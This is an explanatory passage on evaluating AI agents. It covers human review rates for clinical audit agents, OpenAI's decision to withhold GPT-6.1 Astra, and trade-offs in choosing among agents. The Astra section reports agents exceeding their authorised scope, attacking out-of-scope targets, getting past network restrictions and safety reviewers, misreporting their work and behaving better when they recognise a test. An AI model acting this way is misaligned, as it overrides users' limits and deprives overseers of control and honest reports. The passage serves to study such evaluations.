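Whether a patch is usable also depends on the team. Someone writing a script to run once can accept most of the patches that METR's maintainers rejected for style, so GPT-5's lower code quality would matter little. On a project that others will maintain for years, a reviewer has to request changes to the same patches or rewrite the code.

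## The human review that two equally accurate clinical agents need

Reviewing everything an agent produces uses up much of the time it saves, so a firm would rather review only the cases the agent probably got wrong. The number it must review depends on how often the agent is right and how well anyone can tell its errors from its successes. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measures the review rate of 16 agents, which is the share of an agent's cases that must go to a human before anyone uses the result. The researchers work at Scale AI, which sells evaluation services, and READY is their procedure for finding this rate.

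The cases come from *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of clinical audits built from real, de-identified hospital records. Clinicians wrote 25 audit scenarios, which the researchers applied to individual patients to make 750 cases. In one scenario, the agent must decide whether a patient in intensive care developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It has to find the scan and the relevant blood tests in the record, apply the medical definition and answer yes, no, "lack of data" or "medically ambiguous". It also states its confidence as a percentage.

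### From stated confidence to a review rate

READY works in four steps:

1. Run the agent on every case, and record its confidence and whether its verdict was right.
2. On half of the cases, the development set, find the cheapest confidence threshold that meets a reliability target. The hospital would accept verdicts at or above the threshold and send the rest to a clinician.
3. Freeze the threshold.
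4. Apply it to the other half, the held-out set, and check whether the agent and the reviewers together still meet the target.

A case goes to review after the agent has finished, so the researchers can try every threshold on the same runs. They would need new runs if reviewers could interrupt the agent and change what it did next.

The reliability of the whole system is

R = c·a + (1 − c)·h,

where c is the share of cases accepted without review, a is the agent's accuracy on those cases, and h is the share of reviewed cases that the clinicians get right.

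Suppose two agents are each right on 720 of 1,000 cases, the target is 90% accuracy, and the clinicians who review cases are right 95% of the time. The first agent makes 200 of its 280 errors in the 400 cases where it is least confident. If clinicians review those 400, they get 380 right. The agent gets 520 of the other 600 right, which brings the total to 900 and meets the target with clinicians reviewing 40% of cases.

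The second agent's confidence is unrelated to whether it is right, so it is 72% accurate on whatever cases the hospital accepts. The review rate it needs is

(R − a)/(h − a) = (0.90 − 0.72)/(0.95 − 0.72),

or about 78%. A leaderboard would show the two agents as tied, but the second needs nearly twice as much of the clinicians' time.

READY adds two precautions because a threshold may look best on a few hundred cases by chance. The threshold has to beat the target by five percentage points on the development set. On the held-out set, the agent qualifies only if the one-sided 95% lower confidence bound reaches the target. Chatrath and colleagues tried 31 targets with each of the 16 agents. Adding the five-point margin raised the share of resulting thresholds that qualified from 46% to 95%.

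### GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5

On the 375 development cases, GPT-5.4 was right on 273 (72.8%) and Claude Sonnet 5 on 272 (72.5%). Both qualified at a target of 76%, but GPT-5.4 needed clinicians to review 39.2% of its held-out cases and Sonnet 5 29.6%. These figures assume that reviewers are right 90% of the time.

With the margin, the thresholds had to reach 81% on the development set. If a hospital had picked cases for review at random, it would have had to review about 48% of them to reach that level with either agent. Picking them by stated confidence reduced that share by roughly 9 percentage points with GPT-5.4 and 19 with Sonnet 5. Discrimination, an agent's tendency to be more confident when it is right, was 0.60 for GPT-5.4 and 0.68 for Sonnet 5. Random ratings would score 0.5. Calibration doesn't matter here because a threshold depends only on the order of the cases.

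The difference in review affects the total cost far more than the price of running the agents does. Scale Labs' *The Cost of Reliable AI* puts that price at $0.73 per case for GPT-5.4 and $0.92 for Sonnet 5. It assumes each review costs $25, so at the review rates above, the total per case is $10.53 with GPT-5.4 and $8.32 with Sonnet 5.

The percentages in the paper's results make it possible to work out what happened on the held-out cases:

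| 375 held-out cases | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's verdict right | 260 (69.3%) | 282 (75.2%) |
| Sent to review | 147 (39.2%) | 111 (29.6%) |
| Agent wrong among these | 65 | 50 |
| Accepted without review | 228 (60.8%) | 264 (70.4%) |
| Agent wrong among these | 50 | 43 |
| Reliability if reviewers are right 90% of the time | 82.8% | 85.6% |
| Lower bound | 79.7% | 82.6% |

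For Sonnet 5, 221 of the 264 accepted verdicts were correct, or 83.7%. The true rate could plausibly be as low as 79.5%, which gives a lower bound of 0.704 × 0.795 + 0.296 × 0.90, or 82.6%.

The table also shows that the two agents were not equally accurate on these cases. Sonnet 5 led by nearly six points, so some of its advantage on the held-out set came from being right more often rather than from detecting its own errors better. Over all 750 cases, it led by 73.9% to 71.1%, a difference that could be due to chance.

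The held-out set is also a weaker test of the gap in review rates than it may seem. It tests whether each threshold is reliable enough, but the review rates follow from thresholds chosen on the development set, where the agents' discrimination differed by slightly less than two standard errors. Chatrath and colleagues picked this pair because the agents had similar accuracy but different discrimination, and selecting a pair this way tends to exaggerate the difference.

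Sonnet 5 also did better at other targets. At 80%, GPT-5.4 needed 59.2% review and Sonnet 5 needed 41.6%. At 71%, their review rates were almost the same, 12.5% for GPT-5.4 and 12.0% for Sonnet 5, but only Sonnet 5 qualified. Its lower bound was 78.3%, so the same threshold would also have passed at 76%. Sonnet 5 therefore probably needs less human review, though the 9.6-point gap is only a rough estimate.

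### How the other agents ranked

Eight of the 16 agents show the main patterns:

| Model | Accuracy (development set) | Discrimination | Review at 76% target | Review at 80% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75.7% | 0.65 | 21.3% | 38.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 0.68 | 22.4% | 37.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 0.65 | 10.9%, did not qualify | 37.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 0.60 | 39.2% | 59.2% |
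| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 0.68 | 29.6% | 41.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 0.56 | 100% | 100% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 66.4% | 0.68 | 33.9% | 61.1% |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 66.4% | 0.71 | 61.9% | 61.9% |

A buyer who chose by accuracy would have got an agent that needed little review. GPT-5.5 was the most accurate agent over all 750 cases and needed the least review of the 15 agents that qualified at 76%. Among those 15, the rank correlation between high accuracy and low review is about 0.67. At 80%, the three agents that tied for first on the development set also needed the least review, with almost no difference between them.

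The rankings by accuracy and by review rate differ more in the middle. GPT-5.4 ranks fourth of the 15 by accuracy but ninth by review rate. Accuracy and discrimination were essentially unrelated across the 16 agents (a correlation of −0.12), so a leaderboard does not show which mid-ranked agents are easy to supervise.

Some of the reversals come from the way agents state their confidence. Each agent used 5 to 36 different confidence values for the 750 cases, so many cases share a value, and a threshold cannot separate them. MiniMax-M3 and Qwen 3.7 Plus are equally accurate, and Qwen's confidence is the better guide, yet Qwen needed nearly twice as much review at the 76% target because its next usable threshold was so strict that the system reached 87.4%. At the 80% target, the two needed about the same amount of review.

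Gemini 3.1 Pro is an extreme case, with only five different confidence values. No threshold short of reviewing everything met the 81% requirement on the development set. But the threshold chosen for the 71% target sent 33.6% of the held-out cases to review and had a lower bound of 80.8%, so it would have passed at 76% as well. The hospital would need to confirm that threshold on new cases before switching to it, because it would otherwise be choosing the threshold on the same cases it used for the test.

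GLM-5.2 failed for the opposite reason. Its accuracy fell from 75.7% on the development set to about 71.5% on the held-out set, and its threshold sent too few cases to review to make up for the loss. Its estimated reliability was 76.2%, just above the target, but the lower bound was 72.5%. Even perfect reviewers would not have helped enough, because they would have seen only 10.9% of cases. The stricter threshold chosen for the 80% target qualified, so the failure does not show that GLM-5.2 is unfit for the work.

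A hospital can also reduce review by considering the type of verdict as well as the agent's confidence. Chatrath and colleagues tested a rule that sends every "lack of data" or "medically ambiguous" verdict to a clinician and applies a confidence threshold to the rest. The rule lowered the average review rate from 53.0% to 48.9% across all targets and agents, although they had expected it to waste reviewers' time because such verdicts can be correct. The agents were right on 86% of their "yes" verdicts but only 54% of their "lack of data" verdicts, and their confidence did not fully reflect this difference.

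At the 76% target, the rule reduced the review rate to 31.2% for GPT-5.4, 21.1% for Sonnet 5 and 52.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A review rate therefore depends on both the agent and the review rule, much as a task score depends on both the model and the scaffold.

### The reviewers in the formula

No clinician reviewed the cases that fell below the thresholds. The 90% success rate is an assumption, and the comparison between GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 depends heavily on it. When Chatrath and colleagues chose new thresholds for other values of h, both agents still qualified at 76%, with these review rates:

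| Assumed reviewer success | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 68.8% | 41.6% |
| 85% | 49.9% | 29.6% |
| 90% | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| 95% | 29.3% | 25.6% |
| 100% | 27.2% | 25.6% |

If reviewers are nearly perfect, the choice between the two agents hardly matters. Weaker reviewers correct fewer errors per review, so the hospital needs many more reviews, and an agent whose confidence is a poor guide to whether it is right becomes much more expensive.

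The benchmark offers some evidence of how accurate reviewers might be. The blog post *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and Xue, 2026) explains that three AI systems produced the reference verdicts and clinicians then checked a sample. The reference matched the clinicians' judgement on 91% of the cases with a defined label, and the two clinicians agreed with each other less than either agreed with the reference. An h of 90% is therefore plausible for a typical case. But reviewers would mostly see harder cases. GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 were each wrong on about 45% of the held-out cases they sent to review, and the features of a record that mislead an agent may also mislead a clinician.

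The agent's verdict could also influence the reviewer. Chatrath and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. A hospital could have clinicians review a sample of the agent's low-confidence cases, and READY can use those measured results instead of an assumed rate.

Until then, the most useful figure may be the lowest reviewer success rate at which an agent's frozen threshold still qualifies. At the 76% target, this is 67.7% for Sonnet 5 and 80.5% for GPT-5.4. A hospital that is unsure how well its reviewers will perform therefore has a reason to prefer Sonnet 5, even if the cost of review doesn't matter.

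The formula also assumes that reviewers do equally well with every agent, and the cost calculation assumes that every review takes the same time. How well reviewers do and how long they take could both depend on how well an agent documents its work. In the benchmark, agents often reached a correct verdict without citing the evidence for it, and the accuracy of their citations depended mainly on the scaffold, which was Codex for GPT-5.4 and Claude Code for Sonnet 5. If a GPT-5.4 report took less than about three quarters as long to review as a Sonnet 5 report (29.6/39.2), GPT-5.4 would need less of the clinicians' time despite its higher review rate.

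### A low target and a narrow definition of success

A 76% target is low for clinical work. GPT-5.5 achieves about that accuracy without review, and the study assumes clinicians working alone would be right 90% of the time. A hospital that deployed one of these agents would therefore accept more errors in return for less work for clinicians. Sonnet 5's 85.6% accuracy on the held-out set implies about 54 errors in 375 cases, compared with about 38 if clinicians did all of them.

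The savings in human review shrink quickly as the target rises. In *Introducing READY*, Xue, Chatrath and Zhu present as one of their main findings that every agent needs review of more than 90% of cases at an 85% target. Much of this comes from the five-point margin, because a threshold for an 85% target has to reach 90% on the development set, the most that the assumed reviewers can achieve by themselves. On the held-out set, Sonnet 5 reached 85% with 29.6% of cases reviewed, and GPT-5.4 with 59.2%.

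Scale Labs' cost page gives much lower review rates for the same 85% target: 35.2% for Sonnet 5 and 57.73% for GPT-5.4. The page doesn't explain how Scale Labs set the thresholds, but 57.73% matches 433 of 750 cases and no whole number of cases out of 375. Scale Labs therefore seems to have used all 750 cases at once, without a held-out test. The figures are reasonable estimates of how much review the agents need, but they lack the statistical assurance that READY is meant to provide.

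The page ranks Sonnet 5 as the cheapest agent at this target, costing $9.72 per case, followed by GPT-5.5 at $9.81. GPT-5.5 costs more to run, but its review rate is two percentage points lower, so it is cheaper overall if a review costs more than about $29. GPT-5.4 ties for ninth at $15.16.

The main results also count a verdict as successful even if the agent reached it through a shortcut that the scenario prohibits. Agents took prohibited shortcuts in 21.9% of all runs. When Chatrath and colleagues counted these runs as failures, accuracy on the development set fell to 68.3% for GPT-5.4 and 65.1% for Sonnet 5. GPT-5.4 was then more accurate but still needed more review (46.9% against 41.6%). This is better evidence than the original near-tie that accuracy and review can rank agents differently, although the gap in review is smaller. Chatrath and colleagues describe both agents as undeployable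 by this standard in their discussion, but their results table shows both qualifying.

A confidence threshold cannot catch errors that an agent makes with full confidence. One patient in the benchmark had cirrhosis, a severe liver disease, and became confused. Such confusion often has a treatable trigger, and the most dangerous possible trigger in this case was an infection of the fluid in the abdomen. Nobody had tested the fluid, so the correct verdict was "lack of data". Thirteen of the 16 agents gave a definite answer anyway, some with up to 100% confidence. Seven ruled out infection based on blood tests, urine tests and a chest X-ray, none of which could show whether the fluid was infected.

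Running the agent again would not reliably expose such errors. Chatrath and colleagues report that agents mostly repeated their wrong answers over three attempts. A hospital that considers a missed infection much worse than other mistakes would need a rule that sends all such cases to a clinician, however confident the agent is. READY allows for an additional limit on severe losses, but the clinical study does not use one.

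### New cases and new workflows

The researchers split the 750 cases at random, so both halves contain patients from the same 25 scenarios. The held-out test therefore shows how a threshold performs on new patients, but not on new kinds of audit question. Its confidence bound assumes that the accepted cases are independent. That is reasonable for a hospital that will keep asking these 25 questions, but probably too optimistic for one that will ask others.

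Xue and colleagues state that a result for one workflow does not transfer to another. Scale Labs' *PSEBench* describes a second READY benchmark, in which a model decides whether a hospital must report a safety incident under Minnesota's rules, but the READY paper gives no results for it. It is therefore still unknown how often equally accurate agents need different amounts of review in other kinds of work.

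Scale AI sells an evaluation service, which the analyst firm Verdantix describes as a tool for comparing models before adoption. Buyers have more reason to pay for such a tool if public leaderboards are a poor guide, so Scale AI has a commercial interest in that conclusion. The announcement claims that agents with identical scores can receive "opposite deployment verdicts", but both agents in its example qualify. The paper is more careful. It reports the review rule that did better than its authors had expected, and it advises comparing agents over a range of targets because results at a single target are noisy.

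Even within one hospital, a threshold can stop working when the patients, the records or the model change. If Sonnet 5's accuracy on accepted cases fell from 84% to 70%, the system's reliability would drop to just under 76%. The review rate might not change, because it depends only on how confident the agent is. Clinicians who saw only low-confidence cases could not detect the drop, so the hospital would also need them to check a random sample of accepted verdicts.

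## OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

A developer can decide not to release an unreliable model, just as a hospital that uses READY does not deploy an agent that misses its reliability target. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a planned October update to its most capable model. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope, meaning the actions, systems and data a user has permitted.

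An agent can exceed its scope and still complete its task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation in which a user asked GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.1 Astra, to add fake users to a test workspace. When the normal route was blocked, the model used administrative access to create them directly in the database, without asking. A grader that checked only for the new users would have recorded a success.

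### What OpenAI stated and what the press reported

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision to the Wall Street Journal. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Jain saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". Jain also mentioned how the model told users about the work it had done. Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*, citing a Reuters report, says OpenAI gave no new release date.

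The Journal also reported that GPT-6.1 Astra behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and, in some tests, did not accurately disclose what it had done. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model could also continue without asking for permission and use outside tools when that might be unsafe. These accounts attribute the findings to OpenAI and Jain rather than to unnamed sources, but mostly paraphrase them.

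None of the accounts gives a failure rate, so they don't support the news agency AFP's stronger claim that the model "often ignored instructions". Hindustan Times' *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper AI model with near-flagship performance* repeats AFP's claim.

GPT-6.1 Astra had become less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before a task is finished. Jain told the Journal that it is difficult to make an agent push through obstacles while staying within its scope.

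Suppose agents are tested on 100 tasks, each with an obstacle. In 80 tasks the obstacle is a technical fault, and in the other 20 it is a limit that the user wants respected. An agent that always works around obstacles might complete all 100 tasks and break 20 limits. It would get a higher task score than an agent that completes the 80 and stops at the 20, although most users would prefer the agent that stops.

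### GPT-6 Astra's record in OpenAI's tests

When GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September, it led several of the benchmarks in the comparison, but not all. Standart's *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара* lists it as leading on ARC-AGI-3 (unfamiliar tasks), FrontierMath Tier 4 (mathematics), Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line work) and Agents' Last Exam (professional tasks).

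It also did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's tests of restraint:

| Share of runs or tasks in which the model... | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| tried to get round a refusal by an automated safety reviewer | 5% | 0% |
| looked for a way past a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| attacked a planted target outside its assignment in a very hard cyber exercise | 55.4% | 0% |
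| caused an unauthorised or harmful outcome in simulated office work | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| received a flag for serious misbehaviour in simulated coding work | 0.135% | 0.063% |

The first three tests ran without OpenAI's production safeguards. The office test included the default instructions on when to ask the user for confirmation. The last row is based on 54,218 tasks, with 73 flags for GPT-5.6 Sol and 34 for GPT-6 Astra, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

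A more serious problem is that a model may behave well because it recognises a test. In the simulated coding work, GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning showed signs that it recognised a test in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI left out the tasks where either model showed such signs, GPT-6 Astra still had 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. This check covers only suspicions that a model writes down.

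Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for deception, found signs of test awareness in half of GPT-6 Astra's samples at the highest reasoning setting. It concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its short evaluation were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

### The UK AI Security Institute's opposite ranking

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra attacked out-of-scope targets in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol (TNW, *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, 2026). The tests took place entirely in simulation and ran without OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters meant to stop dangerous cyber activity.

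The models had to solve difficult security exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be accidentally available. In an earlier set of results in the system card, GPT-6 Astra went outside its scope in 60 of 499 runs (12.0%) when its instructions did not specify whether it could use the internet. When the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly, it went outside its scope in 2 of 500 runs (0.4%).

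The 12.0% is so far below the 29.2% that the two figures probably come from different versions of the test or different ways of counting. Stating the limit still made more difference than the choice of model. It cut GPT-6 Astra's rate by a factor of 30, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was lower than GPT-6 Astra's by a factor of less than five. Clear instructions did not eliminate the behaviour, so a firm would still need technical barriers where one violation could be disastrous.

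The institute's test resembles OpenAI's exercise with the planted target, but the two rank the models in opposite orders. One possible reason is that the planted target was more clearly off limits. OpenAI's training had also penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. TNW's figures count completed attacks, so GPT-5.6 Sol's lower rate may also partly reflect less skill, as with the weak models in AgentDojo.

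GPT-6 Astra often considered whether it was in a simulation, and the institute does not know how far this affected its actions. If it attacked only when it correctly recognised a simulation, the result would be much weaker evidence of how it would act in a real deployment. However, models from other developers have exceeded their assigned scope in real environments after wrongly describing them as simulated.

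Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports the institute's finding alongside the September decision, but the finding concerns GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had already released. It is not evidence about GPT-6.1 Astra, and it did not lead OpenAI to withdraw GPT-6 Astra.

### GPT-6.1 Sol as the alternative

On 29 September, the day after confirming its decision, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* describes the model as nearly matching GPT-6 Astra on coding, computer use and professional work at a fifth of the price. It costs $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, compared with $10 and $50 for GPT-6 Astra.

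The savings on complete tasks are similar. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s new GPT-6.1 Sol gets surprisingly close to Astra*, GPT-6.1 Sol matches GPT-6 Astra on the coding benchmark DeepSWE for about a fifth of the cost. It scores 2.1 points lower on the offline tasks of the computer-use benchmark OSWorld 2.0, for about a seventh of the cost.

OpenAI did publish results on how well GPT-6.1 Sol respects limits:

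| | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures in a computer-use safety stress test | 17.4% | 4.3% | 2.4% |
| Attempts to get round a warning | 64.4% | 23.5% | 17.4% |
| Attempts to bypass an automated safety reviewer | none observed | none observed | none observed |

GPT-6.1 Sol is a large improvement on GPT-6 Sol, but GPT-6 Astra is still better on the first two tests. The third test no longer distinguishes the models. A buyer who saw only the third result would think GPT-6 Sol was as restrained as GPT-6 Astra, although their rates on warnings differ by 47 points.

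Whether GPT-6 Astra's greater restraint is worth its higher price depends on how much a violation costs. Suppose a task costs $5 with GPT-6.1 Sol and $25 with GPT-6 Astra, and both succeed equally often. At the stress-test violation rates, which differ by 1.9 percentage points, GPT-6 Astra is the better choice if a violation costs more than $20/0.019, or about $1,050. Violations should be rarer in ordinary work. If both rates were ten times lower, the break-even cost would be about $10,500.

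The table also gives some indication of how OpenAI decides whether to release a model. The company released GPT-6 Sol on 22 September, six days before it confirmed that it was withholding GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI cannot have applied the same maximum rate on this test to every model unless GPT-6.1 Astra tried to get round more than 64.4% of warnings.

OpenAI may instead hold Astra models to a stricter standard, because GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the cyber capability level it classes as "Critical". It may also require an update to be no worse than its predecessor, or it may have relied mainly on other tests. The warnings test mostly covers low-stakes situations, so a high rate on it need not rule out a release.

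OpenAI does not require Astra models to stay perfectly within scope either. On 29 September it also launched dots, always-on agents that run on GPT-6 Astra. In one test, the agent worked through a series of tasks whose permissions often changed without the user saying so. The agent committed moderate scope violations in 8.6% of runs with five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% of runs with ten. OpenAI observed no severe violations in these runs.

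### Incidents, competition and the timing

The decision followed incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents exceeded their limits outside simulations. In July, agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a security evaluation. On 20 September, an agent in training got past its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI then paused training and other work with its most capable models. Mint notes that the model in the September incident was not GPT-6.1 Astra.

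OpenAI also acknowledged in September that its agents had browsed US government websites without authorisation, and Australia's prime minister criticised the company for being slow to report an intrusion into a public health portal. After this, another incident involving a newly released flagship model would have been unusually damaging. OpenAI might have accepted the same test results a year earlier.

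Public pressure and test results could both have influenced the decision, since pressure may lead a company to set a stricter standard and tests then show whether a model meets it. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI introduced alignment evaluations that a new Astra model had to pass before employees could use it widely. That rule applied to internal use, but it shows the company had already begun to make access depend on such tests.

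OpenAI may also have had a commercial motive. GPT-6.1 Sol was so close to GPT-6 Astra in performance, at a fifth of the price, that OpenAI had less need for an expensive update. But none of the reports gives evidence of such a motive, and competition gave OpenAI a reason to release the update soon.

Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 overtook GPT-6 Astra on some coding benchmarks in the following weeks. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon passed GPT-6 Astra on a combined index of model performance and launched at a lower price. Releasing GPT-6.1 Astra might not have kept OpenAI ahead, but withholding it was a commercial risk.

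The delay was short. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, two to seven weeks late, depending on which day in October it had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 62 on the same index, compared with about 57 for GPT-6 Astra, and cost $4.00 per task instead of $6.24. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the launch came days before Anthropic's stock-market debut and while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

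### What outsiders could check

OpenAI's September explanation is credible evidence that a behavioural measurement can stop a release, because a named executive gave specific reasons and the company held back a model that had improved at completing complex tasks. It is weaker evidence about how the two Astra models compare. The announcement did not include failure rates, numbers of runs or a threshold, so outsiders could not tell whether GPT-6.1 Astra was slightly or much worse than GPT-6 Astra.

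System cards normally accompany releases. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, has sections on warnings, the automated reviewer and the planted target for GPT-6.1 Terra, another model in the series. If a developer publishes such results only for models it releases, readers can see which failure rates it accepted but not which it rejected. They would need both to work out its threshold for release.

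Even a published rate for GPT-6.1 Astra would be hard to compare with another model's unless both had taken the same version of the test. When OpenAI revised several of its tests in September, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of attempts to get round the safety reviewer rose from 5% to 7.3%, and its rate of attacks on the planted target rose from 55.4% to 59.6%. A difference of a few points between two Astra models could easily come from such a revision.

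Outside testing would also help. The UK institute and OpenAI ranked GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol differently on closely related questions, so a developer's own tests may miss situations where a new model is worse. An outside evaluator with access to both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra could have checked whether the decline OpenAI found also appeared in other tests.

Some buyers might have preferred GPT-6.1 Astra despite its faults. If a firm runs its agent in an environment with no outside connections and nothing valuable to damage, many scope violations do little harm, and a more persistent agent could be worth having. The firm would still have to check the agent's reports about its work, because they could be misleading. OpenAI's decision applied to all customers, including those whose own controls would have contained most of the violations.

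## Choosing an agent from several measurements

Two firms can have the same measurements of the same agents and still be right to choose different ones. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2020), in *Utility is in the Eye of the User*, explain why using the economic concept of utility, which here means the benefit a user gets from a model. That benefit depends on the model's accuracy, price, speed and robustness. They treat a leaderboard as a user whose utility depends only on a model's rank.

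On this view, a leaderboard ignores both robustness and the resources a model uses to make predictions. It also gives no credit for an improvement that leaves a model's rank unchanged. In one example, two simple models score 78% and 81% on a task and a large one scores 92%. The leaderboard gives no incentive to build a lightweight model that scores 85%, although some users would prefer it to all three.

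Patel and colleagues' summary of the argument, that leaderboard ranks reflect a user's utility "only by accident", is stronger than the original. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky accept that a more accurate model is never worse for a user if everything else is equal, so some agreement between rank and utility is guaranteed. But it is a matter of chance whether the properties a leaderboard omits favour the same model. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's paper is an opinion piece and does not measure how often this happens.

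They recommend that leaderboards publish the missing figures so users can set their own weights and filter out models that don't meet their minimum requirements.

### Dominance, limits and weights

Take three invented agents:

| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 84% | 79% | 72% |
| Violation rate | 4% | 1% | 1% |
| Attack success rate | 15% | 3% | 5% |
| Price per task | $1.20 | $0.90 | $0.15 |

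The least controversial way to decide is to discard every agent that another one dominates. *When Metrics Disagree* (2026) defines one option as dominating another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. This method requires no opinion about which measure matters most, but it often leaves several agents. Here it leaves all three, because A has the highest success rate, B the lowest attack success rate and C the lowest price. Adding measures can make the method less useful, because each agent is then more likely to be best at something.

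The same problem occurs in real systems. Patel and colleagues describe two ways for an agent to look up information about industrial equipment. A single search gave 50% to 68% accuracy in 9 to 20 seconds. A search in several steps reached about 90% but took around two minutes and used 4.5 to 10 times as many tokens, so neither method is better on every measure.

A buyer can instead set limits on the measures that matter most for safety, discard the agents that exceed them, and choose the remaining agent with the lowest expected cost. As in the break-even rule, expected cost is the price plus the failure rate times the loss from a failure.

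The third method multiplies each measure by a weight and adds the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, with weights that sum to 1.

This always produces a ranking, even when no agent dominates another.

### Three uses for the same agents

Suppose a firm considers A, B and C for three jobs. In the first, the agent issues refunds unattended. A failed refund costs $40, and the firm allows a violation rate of at most 2% and an attack success rate of at most 5%. In the second, the agent drafts replies using only internal documents, and an employee reviews every draft, so a failure costs $5. In the third, it does research in an isolated environment, where a failure wastes $100 of work but can do no other damage. The firm sets no limit on either rate for the last two jobs.

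| Job | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unattended refunds | $7.60, exceeds both limits | $9.30 | $11.35 | B |
| Reviewed drafts | $2.00 | $1.95 | $1.55 | C |
| Isolated research | $17.20 | $21.90 | $28.15 | A |

For refunds, B's expected cost is $0.90 + 0.21 × $40 = $9.30. The other figures follow in the same way.

Without the limits, B would never be the cheapest choice, because C has the lowest expected cost when a failure costs less than $8.75 and A has the lowest above that. The firm chooses B for refunds only because of the limits, and B's expected cost is $1.70 more per refund than A's.

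The firm can check whether its limits are worth that much. A breaks a rule in three more runs out of 100 than B, so even without attacks, the limits save more than they cost if the average violation causes more than about $57 in additional losses ($1.70/0.03). If violations cost only $10 each and attacks are very rare, the limits are too strict and the firm should use A.

In *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, Zellinger and Thomson (2025) also put a price on mistakes, as well as on delays and questions that a model declines to answer. On difficult mathematics questions, reasoning models were the better choice once a mistake cost more than one cent. They conclude that users should typically choose the most powerful model available, because errors usually cost far more than running the model. This is good advice for the isolated research, but for refunds it would lead the firm to choose A.

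### What an average hides

A weighted score lets a good result on one measure make up for a bad result on another. This is dangerous when the bad result is a rare disaster, because an agent that occasionally causes one scores almost the same on that measure as an agent that never does. Suppose Agent P completes 95% of its tasks but deletes a customer database once in 1,000 tasks, while Agent Q completes 90% and never deletes one. With equal weights on task success and on the share of tasks without a deletion, P scores 0.975 and Q scores 0.95.

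If a deletion costs $200,000 and a failure costs $40, P's deletions cost an average of $200 per task, while its extra successes save only $2 per task. Q gets the higher weighted score only if the weight on avoiding deletions is more than 50 times the weight on success, and few people would pick such a weight by intuition.

Expected cost is also a weighted sum, with the dollar loss from each kind of failure as its weight. A firm can therefore add measures together, provided it considers what each kind of failure costs when it chooses the weights. Limits are useful when nobody can estimate that cost, when the firm could not survive the loss, or when the law forbids the act regardless of the savings.

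When failures are cheap to fix and reversible, a composite in dollars is better than limits. If an employee can correct a broken style rule in a draft for 50 cents, an agent that breaks the rule in 6% of drafts adds an average of three cents per draft in corrections. A 5% limit would exclude that agent even if it saved a dollar elsewhere. The limit would also accept an agent that scored 5.0% and exclude one that scored 5.1%, although most tests could not distinguish the two.

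Another problem with composites without units is that the result depends on how the measures are scaled. Consider a composite that gives equal weight to success, absence of violations, resistance to attack and low price. If only price is rescaled to run from 0 for the most expensive agent to 1 for the cheapest, C wins with 0.92, ahead of B with 0.76. If all four measures are rescaled this way, B wins by 0.717 to 0.708.

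Adding an agent that nobody would choose can change the winner. Suppose Agent D has a success rate of 75%, a violation rate of 2%, an attack success rate of 60% and a price of $1.00. B dominates D. But adding D stretches the scale for attack success rates, which shrinks the difference between B and C on that scale, and C overtakes B by 0.74 to 0.72.

*When Metrics Disagree* selects the option on the Pareto frontier that is closest to a hypothetical option with the best value on every measure. But *Unique Preference Aggregation in Design and Decision Making* (2026) gives an example in which two common ways of measuring that distance rank the options differently.

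### CLEAR and "production success"

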